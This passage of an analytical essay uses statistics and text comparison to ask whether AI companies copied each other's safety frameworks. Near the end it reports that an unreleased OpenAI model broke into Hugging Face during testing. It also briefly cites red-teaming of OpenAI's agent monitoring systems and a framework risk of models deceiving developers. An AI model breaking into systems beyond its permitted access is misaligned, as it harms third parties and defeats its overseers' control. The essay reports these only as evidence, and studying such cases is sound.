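One reply is to measure the shocks, as Van den Bulte and Lilien did. They treated advertising as a stock that fades, and found that a monthly loss of 25% fit best:

stock this month = new advertising + 0.75 × stock last month

A researcher could build the same measure for METR from a dated list of its meetings, drafts and offers of help to each company. The researcher would have to estimate the rate of fading separately, because an executive may remember a policy proposal for longer than a doctor remembers an advertisement. If the effect of METR's September 2023 guide faded by 25% a month, less than 1% of it would have remained by February 2025, so only continued promotion could have contributed to the cluster. Records for each company would be far more useful than a monthly total, which would have the same weakness as the advertising data.

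Promoters could also create the differences in exposure that analysts need. If METR wants companies to take up a new practice, it could approach a randomly chosen half of them first. A higher rate of adoption in that half would show METR's effect. If the companies it hadn't yet approached adopted faster when their close rivals were in the first half, that would be good evidence of influence between companies, because METR would have chosen those rivals at random.

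An easier option is a placebo test using precautions that rivals can't see and so can't imitate, such as hiring for internal safety teams. If hidden and published precautions rose together in late 2023, a common shock would be the more likely explanation. If only the published ones rose, and mostly among Anthropic's rivals, influence would be more plausible, though companies might also have wanted to impress governments. Shalizi and Thomas describe a related method, comparing the apparent influence of a real contact with that of a third party who is just as similar but couldn't have had any influence. For companies, the third party might be a developer that wrote a policy in secret.

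When none of this is possible, Manski recommends reporting a range instead of a single estimate, starting with what the data show without any assumptions and then adding assumptions one at a time. Take the question of how many of the eleven later publishers would not have published when they did without Anthropic:

| Assumption added | Possible number |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 11 |
| The seven companies of February and March 2025 were meeting a deadline that would have existed without Anthropic | 0 to 4 |
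| Naver and Google DeepMind were also responding to the Seoul summit, which would have gone the same way without Anthropic | 0 to 2 |

Only OpenAI and Magic are left in the last row. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" says that conclusions become less credible as their assumptions become stronger. The assumptions here are open to dispute because Anthropic's policy may have helped shape what governments asked for at Seoul. The lower end stays at zero throughout because the dates are consistent with all eleven having acted independently of Anthropic.

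### Two announcements in the fall of 2026

Two recent adoptions show how these problems combine. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like that of employees, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. About a month later, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with the outside groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The order of these announcements alone does not show that OpenAI followed Anthropic.

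However, both companies had signed the White House Accord on September 29 and promised in it to hire an outside auditor. Suppose that the Accord led each company to make an announcement of this kind independently, at a random time between that day and December 5. The chance that the announcements would fall within 31 days of each other is 1 − (36/67)², or about 71%. Even if influence guaranteed a gap that short, the gap would be only 1/0.71, or about 1.4, times as likely under influence as under the Accord alone. The order of the announcements adds little evidence, because if OpenAI had gone first, people would be asking whether Anthropic had followed OpenAI.

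The Accord isn't a very good explanation either. Anthropic made its announcement 16 days after signing, which is little time to negotiate access for six outsiders and agree on what they may publish. If OpenAI was responding to Anthropic's announcement, it had about a month to reach terms with four organizations. Both companies probably started negotiating earlier.

There is some direct evidence of this for OpenAI. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), which came out a week after Anthropic's announcement, describes three weeks of tests by two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. OpenAI had given them deep access to its internal systems. The tests must have begun before Anthropic's announcement, so OpenAI didn't need Anthropic's example to give METR access.

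The two arrangements are also alike in ways that the Accord doesn't explain. Both put evaluators inside the company and let them publish their findings, with some redactions. OpenAI could have copied this from Anthropic, but METR is a party to both and could have asked both companies for similar terms. OpenAI's agreements with the three other groups are harder to attribute to METR.

Differences in exposure can't help here, because OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Accord, had both worked with METR before, and are close rivals. The other four signatories, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, would make a better comparison if their past contact with METR varied enough. The most useful evidence would be the date each company began negotiating, which METR's staff must know for at least METR's own two agreements. If OpenAI's talks with METR began before October 15, Anthropic's announcement could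 have affected when OpenAI went public, but not its decision to start talks.

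## How much a dozen adoption dates can show

Even an analyst who had measured every common cause would have only eleven companies that published a safety framework after Anthropic. Mallinson and Jansa report similarly small numbers in political science, where the early diffusion studies they peer-review sometimes include only 8 to 12 adoptions out of a possible 50.

To test how far such studies can be trusted, they took 83 policies that at least 42 US states eventually adopted, and worked out what a researcher would have found at each stage of a policy's spread. For lotteries, their first model covers 1964 to 1973, by which time five states had adopted. The next adds Maine, which adopted in 1974, and the last runs to 2013, with 44 adopters. They used the same ten variables for every policy, including the share of a state's neighbors that had already adopted and how similar the state's ideology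 was to that of earlier adopters.

With fewer than about 20 adoptions, the coefficients on neighbors changed substantially as new adoptions came in, and occasionally switched sign. After that they mostly leveled off, but their statistical significance kept coming and going:

| Policy | Variable | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| Lotteries | Neighbors | Not in the first model, but in all later ones |
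| Tougher penalties for shoplifting | Neighbors | Only in the second model |
| Protections for victims of sex crimes | Neighbors | Not with 30 adopters, then yes, not with 40, yes with 48 |
| Anti-hazing laws | Ideology | Only with 16 to 19 adopters |
| Living wills | Ideology | In the first two models, then less and less |

A researcher who studied anti-hazing laws after 17 states had adopted them would have reported that they spread along ideological lines. After a few more adoptions, the same analysis would no longer have supported that finding. Cox models gave very similar results, so the choice of a logit model doesn't explain the change.

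Only 22 of the 83 policies ever showed a significant effect of neighbors, and some of those 22 are probably false positives. Testing a growing data set ten times at the 5% level gives about a 19% chance of at least one significant result when there is no effect. With ten models per policy, chance alone would produce at least one significant result for about 16 of the 83 policies. The neighbor effect for lotteries is more convincing because it stayed significant for forty years of data. Mallinson and Jansa stress that their models leave out variables specific to each policy, so a careful study of one policy might give steadier results.

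### Early and late adopters

Estimates can also change because early and late adopters act for different reasons, and a model fitted halfway through a policy's spread mostly describes the states that adopted first. Mallinson and Jansa describe a "life course" of policies. A few innovators with money and wide contacts go first, and early adopters follow leaders that are nearby or share their politics. Others wait until public opinion shifts or the policy has become normal. Laggards, who are suspicious of the policy, may hold out until their own institutions or politics change.

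The same could easily be true of AI companies. Suppose that close rivalry with Anthropic quadrupled the hazard for the first four companies that followed it and made no difference to the next seven, which had a deadline to meet. A study that ended in January 2025 would find a hazard ratio of about 4. One that ended two months later would find roughly 1.7, the average of the two effects on the log scale, weighted by the number of adoptions. Each estimate would be right for its own period, but neither would show what leads AI companies in general to adopt a practice.

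Mallinson and Jansa think early studies are worth doing, provided that researchers limit their conclusions to early adoption. They don't set a minimum number of adoptions. If researchers waited until a policy had spread everywhere, they would study only the successes.

### The precision of eleven adoptions

The precision of a hazard ratio depends mainly on the number of adoptions. *Designs for clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes based on stopping guidelines* gives a simple approximation, in which the variance of the log hazard ratio is the sum of the reciprocals of the numbers of events in the two groups. For two periods with d1 and d2 adoptions:

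standard error = √(1/d1 + 1/d2)

Two companies followed Anthropic before the Seoul pledge, and nine more followed between the pledge and March 2025. The standard error on the log scale is therefore √(1/2 + 1/9), or 0.78. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 1.53, in each direction. Since e^1.53 is 4.6, the interval runs from the estimate divided by 4.6 to the estimate multiplied by 4.6.

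With the best available dates, each period contains 147 company-months, so the estimated hazard ratio is 9/2, or 4.5. The interval runs from 0.97 to 21, which is consistent with anything from no change in the adoption rate after Seoul to a twentyfold rise.

Waiting for more adoptions won't help much, because there are only nineteen companies. Even if all of them had adopted, split as evenly as possible between the two periods, the interval would still run from the estimate divided by 2.5 to the estimate multiplied by 2.5. Narrowing it to a factor of 2 would take 32 adoptions.

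A dozen dates can still reveal a very large effect. In February and March 2025 there were seven adoptions in 24 company-months, compared with four in the previous 270. The rate was about 20 times as high, with an interval from 6 to 67, so it almost certainly rose a great deal. Influence between companies is unlikely to be that strong. Suppose that exposure to a rival's framework doubles the hazard, and that companies are exposed half the time. With eleven adoptions, a standard test would detect the effect only about one time in five. Any significant estimate would also be too large, because an estimated hazard ratio must reach about 3.3 to be significant. For the test to detect the effect four times out of five, exposure would have to multiply the hazard by at least 5.4.

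Every additional variable makes this worse. A common rule of thumb, which *Analysis of recurrent events in cluster randomised trials* discusses, is ten events per variable, so eleven adoptions can support one variable. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* disputes the rule, and Berry and Berry's lottery study had fewer than four adoptions for each of its seven variables. But a model of safety frameworks with terms for exposure, size, safety staff, government pressure and time would have only about two adoptions per variable.

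### What the simple formula assumes

The formula assumes that the hazard is constant within each period, but after Seoul it rose from 1.6% a month until the end of January 2025 to 29% a month over the next two months. The 4.5 averages over both stretches.

The simple formula also assumes that the log hazard ratio roughly follows a normal distribution, which is doubtful with only two adoptions in one period. An exact calculation avoids this assumption. The two periods have the same number of company-months, so if the rate never changed, each of the eleven adoptions was equally likely to fall in either. The chance of two or fewer in the first period is then 67 in 2,048, or 3.3%, which doubles to 6.5% for a two-sided test. The exact 95% interval for the hazard ratio runs from 0.93 to 43, and its upper end is about twice the one from the simple formula.

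The most serious assumption is that the adoptions are independent. Six companies published in February 2025, around a deadline they had all accepted. If the deadline prompted all six to publish, their dates are closer to one observation than to six. Counting the seven adoptions of February and March as a single event leaves three events after Seoul instead of nine. The standard error rises to √(1/2 + 1/3), or 0.91, and the interval widens to a factor of 6 in each direction.

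The bunched adoptions are even less informative than that for a study of influence. Once a model gives February 2025 its own baseline, the six adoptions can show only which companies published, not why the rate rose. That leaves five adoptions for estimating everything else about timing.

### When nobody in a group adopts

With so few adoptions, some groups will have none, and the logit model then can't give a finite estimate of the group's effect. In the earlier comparison for February 2025, six of twelve signatories published a framework and none of seven non-signatories did. If the non-signatories' hazard was 10%, the chance that none of the seven would adopt is 48%. That chance rises to 93% at a hazard of 1% and to 99.3% at 0.1%. A lower hazard always fits better, so the estimated effect of signing grows without limit.

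Statisticians call this *separation*. It is complete if a variable predicts every outcome perfectly, and quasi-complete if, as here, only one of its values does. Software often stops at some large coefficient and reports it with an enormous standard error. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* warns that such estimates are rather arbitrary and depend on the software's settings. Separation is probably why the coefficient on neighbors was around −100 for five of Mallinson and Jansa's policies when only a handful of states had adopted them. Cox models have the same problem, which *A Statistical Note on Analyzing and Interpreting Individual-Level Epidemiological Data* (Yoneoka and Saito, 2015) calls "monotone likelihood".

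The usual remedy is *Firth's method*, which adds a penalty to the likelihood to keep the estimate finite. *Separation and Rare Events* (Beiser-McGrath 2020) explains that, with a single yes-or-no variable, this amounts to adding half a case to each cell of the table. The signatories then have 6.5 adoptions and 6.5 non-adoptions, and the others have 0.5 and 7.5, so the odds ratio is (6.5/6.5) / (0.5/7.5), or 15.

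That is a usable number, but a rough 95% interval around it runs from 0.7 to about 320. *Cause-specific hazards of antiretroviral therapy programmatic adherence, defaulting and mortality*, a study of HIV patients in which few died, had a similar result. The ordinary Cox model produced an extremely large hazard ratio for tuberculosis status. Firth's method brought it down to 7.6, but with so few deaths the interval ran from 0.73 to 1,041.

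Firth's method can even reverse the direction of an effect. Beiser-McGrath shows this with data on pairs of countries, which record 62 wars in about 455,000 observations where at least one country lacked nuclear weapons and none in the 805 where both had them. The method in effect adds half a case to each cell, which makes war look about four and a half times as likely between nuclear powers as between other pairs. The same could happen with the nineteen signatories, which had eleven adoptions in 366 company-months between October 2023 and December 2025. Suppose ten of those company-months came just after a company had lost its head of safety, and none of the ten included an adoption. The adjusted rates would be 0.5/11, or 4.5%, after such a departure and 11.5/357, or 3.2%, otherwise, so losing the head of safety would appear to encourage adoption.

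The earlier figure of 3.4% for signatories and non-signatories came from an *exact test*, which doesn't require estimating a coefficient. The test works even when a group has no adoptions, but in that case it can't put an upper limit on the effect. Adjusting it for several company traits at once is also hard with so few cases.

### Starting from a prior

A *Bayesian* analysis combines the data with a prior, which describes how plausible each effect size was before seeing the data. Beiser-McGrath recommends a prior centered on zero that doesn't depend on the other coefficients, because in a standard model such a prior keeps the estimate from reversing direction. One widely used version makes large effects unlikely but possible.

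Under separation, however, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. Rainey's technical appendix (2016) proves that for very large effects, the posterior is proportional to the prior. The percentages above show why. Seven non-adoptions are only 7% more likely under a hazard of 0.1% than under one of 1%, so they provide little evidence for either. Firth's method also has a built-in prior. Rainey (2016), in *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models*, found that it often gives smaller estimates and narrower intervals than even highly skeptical priors would, so it isn't as neutral as it appears.

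Priors matter even without separation. Here is the Seoul comparison again, using the simple formula and normal priors on the log hazard ratio, centered on no change:

| Belief before seeing the data (95% range for the hazard ratio) | Estimate afterward | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No prior | 4.5 | 0.97 to 21 |
| Between 1/50 and 50 | 3.7 | 0.9 to 15 |
| Between 1/4 and 4 | 2.0 | 0.7 to 5.4 |

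Someone who doubted beforehand that the rate could change more than fourfold would conclude that it had roughly doubled, while someone with few expectations would conclude that it had nearly quadrupled. Neither prior is unreasonable. With eleven adoptions, different priors will often give different results, so the honest course is to report the results under several.

### Pooling several practices

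*Bring More Data!* compared two ways of dealing with separation, collecting more observations until it disappears and applying Firth's method to the original data. Both worked, though collecting more data was an inefficient way to solve that particular problem. There are hardly any more companies to add to a dataset on safety frameworks, but an analyst could add more practices.

A pooled model stacks the records of several practices in one file, so that each row is one company, one practice and one month:

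log [h(i,q,t) / (1 − h(i,q,t))] = a(q,t) + b × trait(i) + c × exposure(i,q,t)

Here q is the practice, and each practice has its own baseline, a(q,t), because some are cheaper or more popular than others. The coefficient c is the same for all practices, so every adoption helps to estimate it. Ten independent practices, each with two adoptions in one period and nine in the next, would cut the standard error from 0.78 to 0.25 and narrow the interval to a factor of 1.6.

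DellaVigna and Kim used a model of this type for their 602 state laws. To compare laws with very different numbers of adopters, they measured exposure relative to chance. For geography, they took the 15 states closest to a given state and checked whether more of them had adopted the law than chance would predict. If 16 states have a law, about 5 of the 15 should have it by chance, and the measure is close to 0 if about 5 do. If 10 of them have it, the measure is 0.998, near its maximum of 1. The measure also gives some protection against common shocks, because a shock that affects all states equally raises adoption nearby and far away alike, which leaves the measure near 0.

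The estimates are much more precise than a study of one practice could produce. In the 2010s, the coefficient on nearby adopters was 0.42, with a standard error of 0.08, so raising the measure from 0 to 1 increased the odds of adoption by about half. If influence among AI companies is about that strong, a study would need around 190 adoptions to have a good chance of detecting it, even if companies were exposed in half of the company-months.

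Their results also show a danger of pooling. The coefficient on states with similar voting patterns was 0.07 in the 1980s and 0.48 in the 2010s, and by then the strongest predictor was adoption by states under the same party's control. A model that used one coefficient for all seven decades would have described none of them well. When DellaVigna and Kim simulated a law that began in California, it spread mostly through the West with the 1990s coefficients, but to politically similar states in the Northeast and on the West Coast with the 2010s coefficients.

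Pooling doesn't remove confounding, either. DellaVigna and Kim decline to interpret their coefficients as causal, because neighboring states might adopt the same law after visits from the same lobbyist. With more laws, a researcher can estimate the combined effect of lobbying and states' influence on each other more precisely, but can't separate the two.

### Inferring who follows whom

With enough policies, researchers can estimate which actors follow which. *Persistent Policy Pathways* (Desmarais, Harden and Boehmke, 2015) did this for the US states using 187 policies. Its algorithm searches for a set of ties from leaders to followers that would explain as many adoption sequences as possible. The set would include a tie from California to Oregon if Oregon adopted many policies soon after California and no other tie explained those adoptions as well.

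In their 2014 draft, the best-fitting version inferred 300 ties, out of a possible 2,450, from the previous 35 years of adoptions. Only 10 to 20% of the ties joined states that share a border. Earlier rankings had put Florida twelfth or thirteenth, but here it was a major leader because it was often the first to adopt policies that New York and California never adopted. States with more followers also appeared more often in newspaper stories about laws "modeled after" another state's. The correlation was 0.70, or 0.50 on a log scale, which reduces the weight of New York and California.

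The newspaper check supports the general ranking of leaders more than it supports any particular tie. The algorithm ignores the states' own traits, so Desmarais and colleagues tested it on simulated adoptions that depended only on those traits. The algorithm still inferred ties between states, and the ties followed the pattern of the traits. For the same reason, one company could appear to follow another just because the two are similar. A later paper, *A Diffusion Network Event History Estimator* (2023), builds the search for ties into an ordinary hazard model, which can include measured traits, though unmeasured ones remain a problem.

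The method also needs a lot of data. Each network of 300 ties was inferred from about 1,900 adoptions, or roughly six per tie. Twenty companies with the same density of ties would have about 47 ties. At that rate, inferring them would require about 300 adoptions, or 27 practices as widespread as safety frameworks.

### Could company practices form a pool?

Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on 30 indicators, which could serve as a list of candidate practices. But a researcher would have to find up to 480 start dates, and the list would over-represent practices that companies announce.

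A pooled model can give each practice its own risk set, so that system cards count only in months with a release. Assuming that exposure has the same effect on every practice is harder to justify. Publishing a framework may win customers' trust, while giving outsiders access to unreleased models risks leaks, so rivals might readily copy the first practice and avoid the second. If exposure doubled the odds of adoption for half the practices and halved them for the rest, the pooled estimate could be close to zero.

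Mallinson and Jansa endorse *partial pooling* for such cases. The model estimates a common pattern but lets each practice depart from it, and the practices with the least data stay closest to the average. The simplest version lets only the baseline vary between practices. A version that also lets the effect of exposure vary would suit company practices better, but five or six practices would give only a very rough estimate of how much that effect varies.

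Studying more practices also doesn't add companies to the sample. If the same cautious company adopts everything early, its ten adoptions partly repeat one fact about the company. With ten practices per company and a correlation of 0.3 between them, a standard formula for clustered samples implies that 110 adoptions carry roughly as much information as 30 independent ones. Pledges increase the overlap, because companies that signed the White House commitments took on eight promises on the same day.

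The choice of practices therefore matters more than their number. If Anthropic adopted every practice first and OpenAI always came second, no model could separate Anthropic's influence from the two companies' general readiness to adopt. A useful set needs practices that different companies adopted first, such as safety frameworks at Anthropic, system cards at OpenAI and internal red teams at Microsoft, as well as practices that nobody copied.

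## Copied text and reversals as further evidence

When adoptions are scarce, an analyst can learn more from each one by reading the documents. Two companies that publish in the same month look alike in a hazard model, even if one wrote its framework from scratch and the other copied a rival's. Later changes to the frameworks are also useful evidence, because a publication deadline can explain why a company published but not why it later weakened its commitments.

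### Measuring copied text

Much of the work on copied text also comes from US states. In *Text as Policy*, Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018) compared about 500,000 state bills using *local alignment*, a technique biologists use to find matching stretches of DNA. To find similar sequences of words, the algorithm lines up two passages, adds points for each matching word, subtracts points for each mismatch or gap, and keeps the highest-scoring stretch.

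Suppose a match earns 2 points and a mismatch or gap costs 1. Here are three invented sentences:

- We will stop training if the model crosses a capability threshold.
- We will pause training if the model crosses a threshold.
- Once a system becomes dangerous, nobody may train it further.

The first two sentences share nine words in the same order, with one mismatch and one gap, so they score 18 − 2 = 16. The third makes roughly the same commitment as the first but shares only the word "a" with it, so that pair scores 2. *Cosine similarity* is a simpler measure that ignores word order and here runs from 0 to 1. It gives 0.86 for the first pair and 0.10 for the second. Both measures miss paraphrase, so a low score is weak evidence that two documents are independent. This limits their use for studying AI companies, which may prefer not to use a competitor's vocabulary.

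*Text as Policy* checked its scores against three things researchers already knew about the bills. Bills shared more text when their sponsors had similar ideologies and when an association of state legislatures had classified them under the same policy. States also shared more text when earlier research had inferred from adoption dates that one tended to follow the other. The last result gives some support to inferences from dates, although similar states might adopt similar laws in similar words without either following the other.

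A document can also have several sources. LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* describes how researchers traced parts of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health care law, to earlier bills. The bill that became the Act began as seven pages about mortgage help for military personnel, and the final law ran to 900 pages. Crediting a whole safety framework to whoever published one first makes as little sense as crediting the whole Act to the original bill's sponsor.

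### What the frameworks have in common

METR's collections of excerpts allow a rough comparison by hand. The counts below come from the March 2025 edition of METR's survey and leave out Anthropic's own policy:

| Element | In Anthropic's policy | In the other eleven frameworks | Other possible sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Levels, modeled on biosafety levels | From the start | None in METR's excerpts | None known |
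| Capability thresholds that call for new safeguards | From the start | 8 | METR's 2023 guide, the Seoul text |
| Biological weapons as a named threat | Yes | 10 | White House commitments |
| Cyberattacks as a named threat | Under assessment, not a formal category | 9 | White House commitments, OpenAI |
| Automated AI research as a named threat | Since October 2024 | 5 | OpenAI |

The AI Safety Levels were the most recognizable part of Anthropic's policy, but they didn't spread. Some later frameworks are closer to OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's. Microsoft's critical risk level includes helping an expert to "develop a highly dangerous novel threat", and OpenAI's 2023 framework contains the same six words, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Microsoft also rates dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical, as OpenAI did in 2023, but this proves little because security specialists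 grade software flaws on the same scale. Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" resemble Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels".

The practice of covering automated AI research in safety frameworks may have spread in the opposite direction. OpenAI's framework covered it in December 2023 under "model autonomy". Anthropic added a threshold for it only in October 2024, according to its change log. If one company borrowed the idea from the other, Anthropic was probably the borrower, but both could have taken it from researchers who had worried about automated AI research for years.

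For companies that published after the Seoul summit, the if-then structure, in which a dangerous ability triggers a stricter safeguard, is almost no evidence of Anthropic's influence, even though it is the element that best fits Anthropic's claim. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, notes that the Seoul commitments already contained the core elements of these policies, including the thresholds. If 90% of companies that had studied Anthropic's policy would include thresholds, and 80% of those that had read only the Seoul text would too, then finding thresholds in a framework multiplies the odds that the company had studied Anthropic's policy by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1.

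The structure is better evidence in the case of OpenAI's first framework, which came out before the Seoul summit. But METR's guide had offered sample language for the same structure since September 2023.

### How a template imitates copying

*Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, by Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin, uses nearly 1,000 leaked proposals that a business lobbying group wrote for state legislators. If two states each copy the same proposal, their laws will match closely even if neither state has looked at the other's law. A researcher without the leaked proposals could easily conclude that the later state had copied the earlier one.

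When the template is available, comparing it with both documents can show whether one company copied from the other or each drew on the template separately. For example, Company A might use 50 sentences from a 100-sentence template, and Company B might later use 10. If B took its sentences straight from the template, without regard to A's choices, about 5 of its 10 should also appear in A's document. The chance that all 10 would appear there is about 1 in 1,700, so if they all do, B probably copied from A.

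The analyst can also delete every template sentence from both documents and see what they still share. Anything distinctive that remains, especially a mistake, points to direct copying. Venezuela's law on tax havens, for example, refers to Mexico's legislature. However, the analyst needs the whole template for this test. METR's guide is public, but any drafts or comments it sent privately to companies are not.

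Laws can be templates too. In 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks in its framework, while OpenAI moved persuasion, a closely related risk, out of its own. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that covers harmful manipulation. OpenAI wrote this document to show how it complies with California's law and the EU code of practice, and the EU code lists harmful manipulation as a risk that companies must address. OpenAI therefore had a reason to include it even if Google DeepMind had never mentioned it, so the change doesn't show that OpenAI came around to Google DeepMind's view.

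### Influence that companies acknowledge

The clearest textual evidence is in two footnotes to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its safety framework. In one, OpenAI writes that its use of Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports "parallels Anthropic's updated RSP". Anthropic had introduced reports with nearly the same names six months earlier. The other footnote says that Meta's recent framework partly informed OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to track.

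"Parallels" is a careful word, and part of the change was only a new name. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company's Capabilities Reports were formerly called the Preparedness Scorecard. Still, companies have little reason to mention a rival that played no part in a change. Suppose a reader thought, from the dates alone, that there was a 50% chance Anthropic had influenced OpenAI's revision. If OpenAI was twenty times as likely to write that footnote if Anthropic had influenced the revision as if it had not, the probability rises to 95%. Twenty is a guess, but even a factor of five would raise it to 83%.

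The footnote is very weak evidence about why OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023. It concerns the contents of a revision sixteen months later, and a company can borrow a useful idea from a rival whatever its reasons for publishing the first version.

Meta published its framework more than a year after OpenAI, so a study of first adoptions could detect influence only from OpenAI to Meta. But the footnote about Meta shows that Meta also influenced OpenAI, about ten weeks after Meta's framework came out.

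### What a withdrawal can add

Like adoptions, reversals may cluster because many companies are responding to the same change in circumstances, just as people all take down their umbrellas when the rain stops. But reversals can rule out some explanations. A steady rise in AI capabilities or public concern might explain why companies adopt frameworks one after another, but it less easily explains why one company would drop a commitment soon after a rival did. For this reason, Adam, whose simulations produced the false positive described earlier, treats reversals as a sign of interdependence.

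The period before any rival acts is also easier to measure for withdrawals than for first adoptions, because a company can abandon a commitment from the day it makes it. An analyst can therefore count how long companies kept a commitment before any rival dropped it.

Reversals can still have common causes, however. If governments lose interest in regulation, voluntary promises become less useful to every company at once. Stronger models can have the same effect. A promise to halt development requires no sacrifice while models are far from the threshold, but it may require a large one when they get close. The leading companies' models tend to get close at about the same time.

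### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

The main revisions by the three companies that published first are:

| Date | Revision | Main changes | Reasons the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 4, 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | Added the risk of a model deceiving its developers | Work with outside experts and experience using the framework |
| March 31, 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.1 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programs; dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level ahead of time | Dangerous abilities don't come in neat levels |
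| April 15, 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Moved persuasion out of the framework; added a clause on rivals | Stronger models, more frequent releases, more developers, and experience |
| May 14, 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Stopped requiring its current security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders | The main dangers at that level don't depend on insiders stealing a model |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Added harmful manipulation | Experience with earlier versions and changing best practices |
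| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Dropped the commitment to pause; turned its most demanding measures into recommendations for the industry | One company can't control the risk alone; thresholds proved ambiguous; the political climate had turned against regulation |
| August 18, 2026 | OpenAI announces a rewrite | New text in preparation | A security incident and a model close to a critical threshold |

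Anthropic published four more versions between April and July 2026. xAI replaced its draft with a final version in August 2025. METR found capability thresholds in both xAI versions, but conditions for halting deployment only in the final one. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened some commitments without clear justification. They add that without a change log, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has adapted its framework sensibly or just weakened it.

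OpenAI's clause on rivals is a written statement of interdependence, because it says OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

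Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote similar clauses before OpenAI did. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened this to any developer about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind likewise warned in its February 2025 version that its own measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, and OpenAI's clause followed in April. This order is consistent with imitation, but also with growing competition, since all three companies could see that more developers were catching up.

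These clauses show that companies are prepared to respond to each other, but not that they have done so. OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment, so its use of the clause would leave a dated record, with a rival's release as the stated cause. Such a record would be far better evidence of influence than the order in which companies published their first frameworks.

### Did anyone follow Anthropic's withdrawal?

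Anthropic's version 3.0 is the clearest withdrawal so far. Besides the pause, the company dropped its promise of security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing its models, and now only recommends this for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards and added regular public reports on risk.

Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace. This argument is about interdependence, but no rival's withdrawal had prompted the change. Anthropic wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen" and that it wanted to prepare for it. Companies also tend to give their most attractive reasons. Williams and Freund mention a less flattering one, that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or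 even a pause.

In the new policy, Anthropic also makes promises that depend on what its competitors do. If it has strong evidence that all its rivals with highly capable models can show they have contained catastrophic risk, it will match or exceed their level of protection, and delay its own models if necessary. If a rival introduces a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy it. A later improvement at Anthropic could therefore be a response to a rival, and its risk reports would be the natural place to look for an explanation.

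OpenAI announced 175 days after Anthropic's change that it was rewriting its own framework, but the reasons it gave were its own. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the framework's critical level for cyberattacks, and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, explains that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face during testing. An analyst with only the dates might count OpenAI's announcement as a second withdrawal that followed the first.

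OpenAI had also planned the rewrite before Anthropic's change. In April 2025, it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a critical level, so Astra's progress was enough to explain a new version in 2026. Constantin reports that OpenAI also paused some training and required new monitoring, which uses about 20% more computing, for its most capable training runs, so it was not simply relaxing its rules. The announcement is almost no evidence that OpenAI was following Anthropic.

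A better test would look at one commitment across several companies. In both March and December 2025, METR credited six companies besides Anthropic with conditions for halting development: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Six companies over nine months gives 54 company-months without a withdrawal.

Suppose some of them drop the conditions in the nine months after Anthropic's change. If the rate of withdrawal had not changed, each withdrawal would be about equally likely to fall in either period. The chance of all of them falling in the later one is 1 in 16 for four withdrawals and 1 in 32 for five. So at least five of the six companies would have to withdraw for the result to be significant at the 5% level, and even then a change in the political climate could be the reason. It would be more convincing if even one company named Anthropic's decision as a reason for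 its own.

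## What hazard studies of AI laws and company codes have found

Nobody appears to have published a hazard study of AI companies' safety practices. The closest work covers AI laws in US states, ethics principles at AI companies, and corporate responsibility programs in Korea. It gives some idea of what a study of safety frameworks might find and how such a study could go wrong.

### AI laws in US states

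Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, asked why some states passed AI laws before others. They started from a national list of 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022. States enacted 27 of these bills, so at most 27 states adopted one, and fewer if any passed more than one.

Parinandi and colleagues began their data in 2017 with the first bill instead of the first law, so they also cover any period before a state had passed an AI law for others to follow. Whether there was such a period depends on what counts as an AI law. They mention that Nevada authorized self-driving vehicles in 2011, and if that counts, a state had already set an example before 2017.

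One study used a logit model in which each state leaves the data after its first AI law. Its two measures of exposure were whether a bordering state had an AI law by the previous year and whether an ideologically similar state had one. Neither had a significant effect. The result was the same for proposed AI bills, which are much more common than laws.

Adoption became more likely over time. That fits the first premise of the timing argument, that the rate rose after the first adoption, but nothing in the results supports the second premise, that the rate would not have risen without that adoption.

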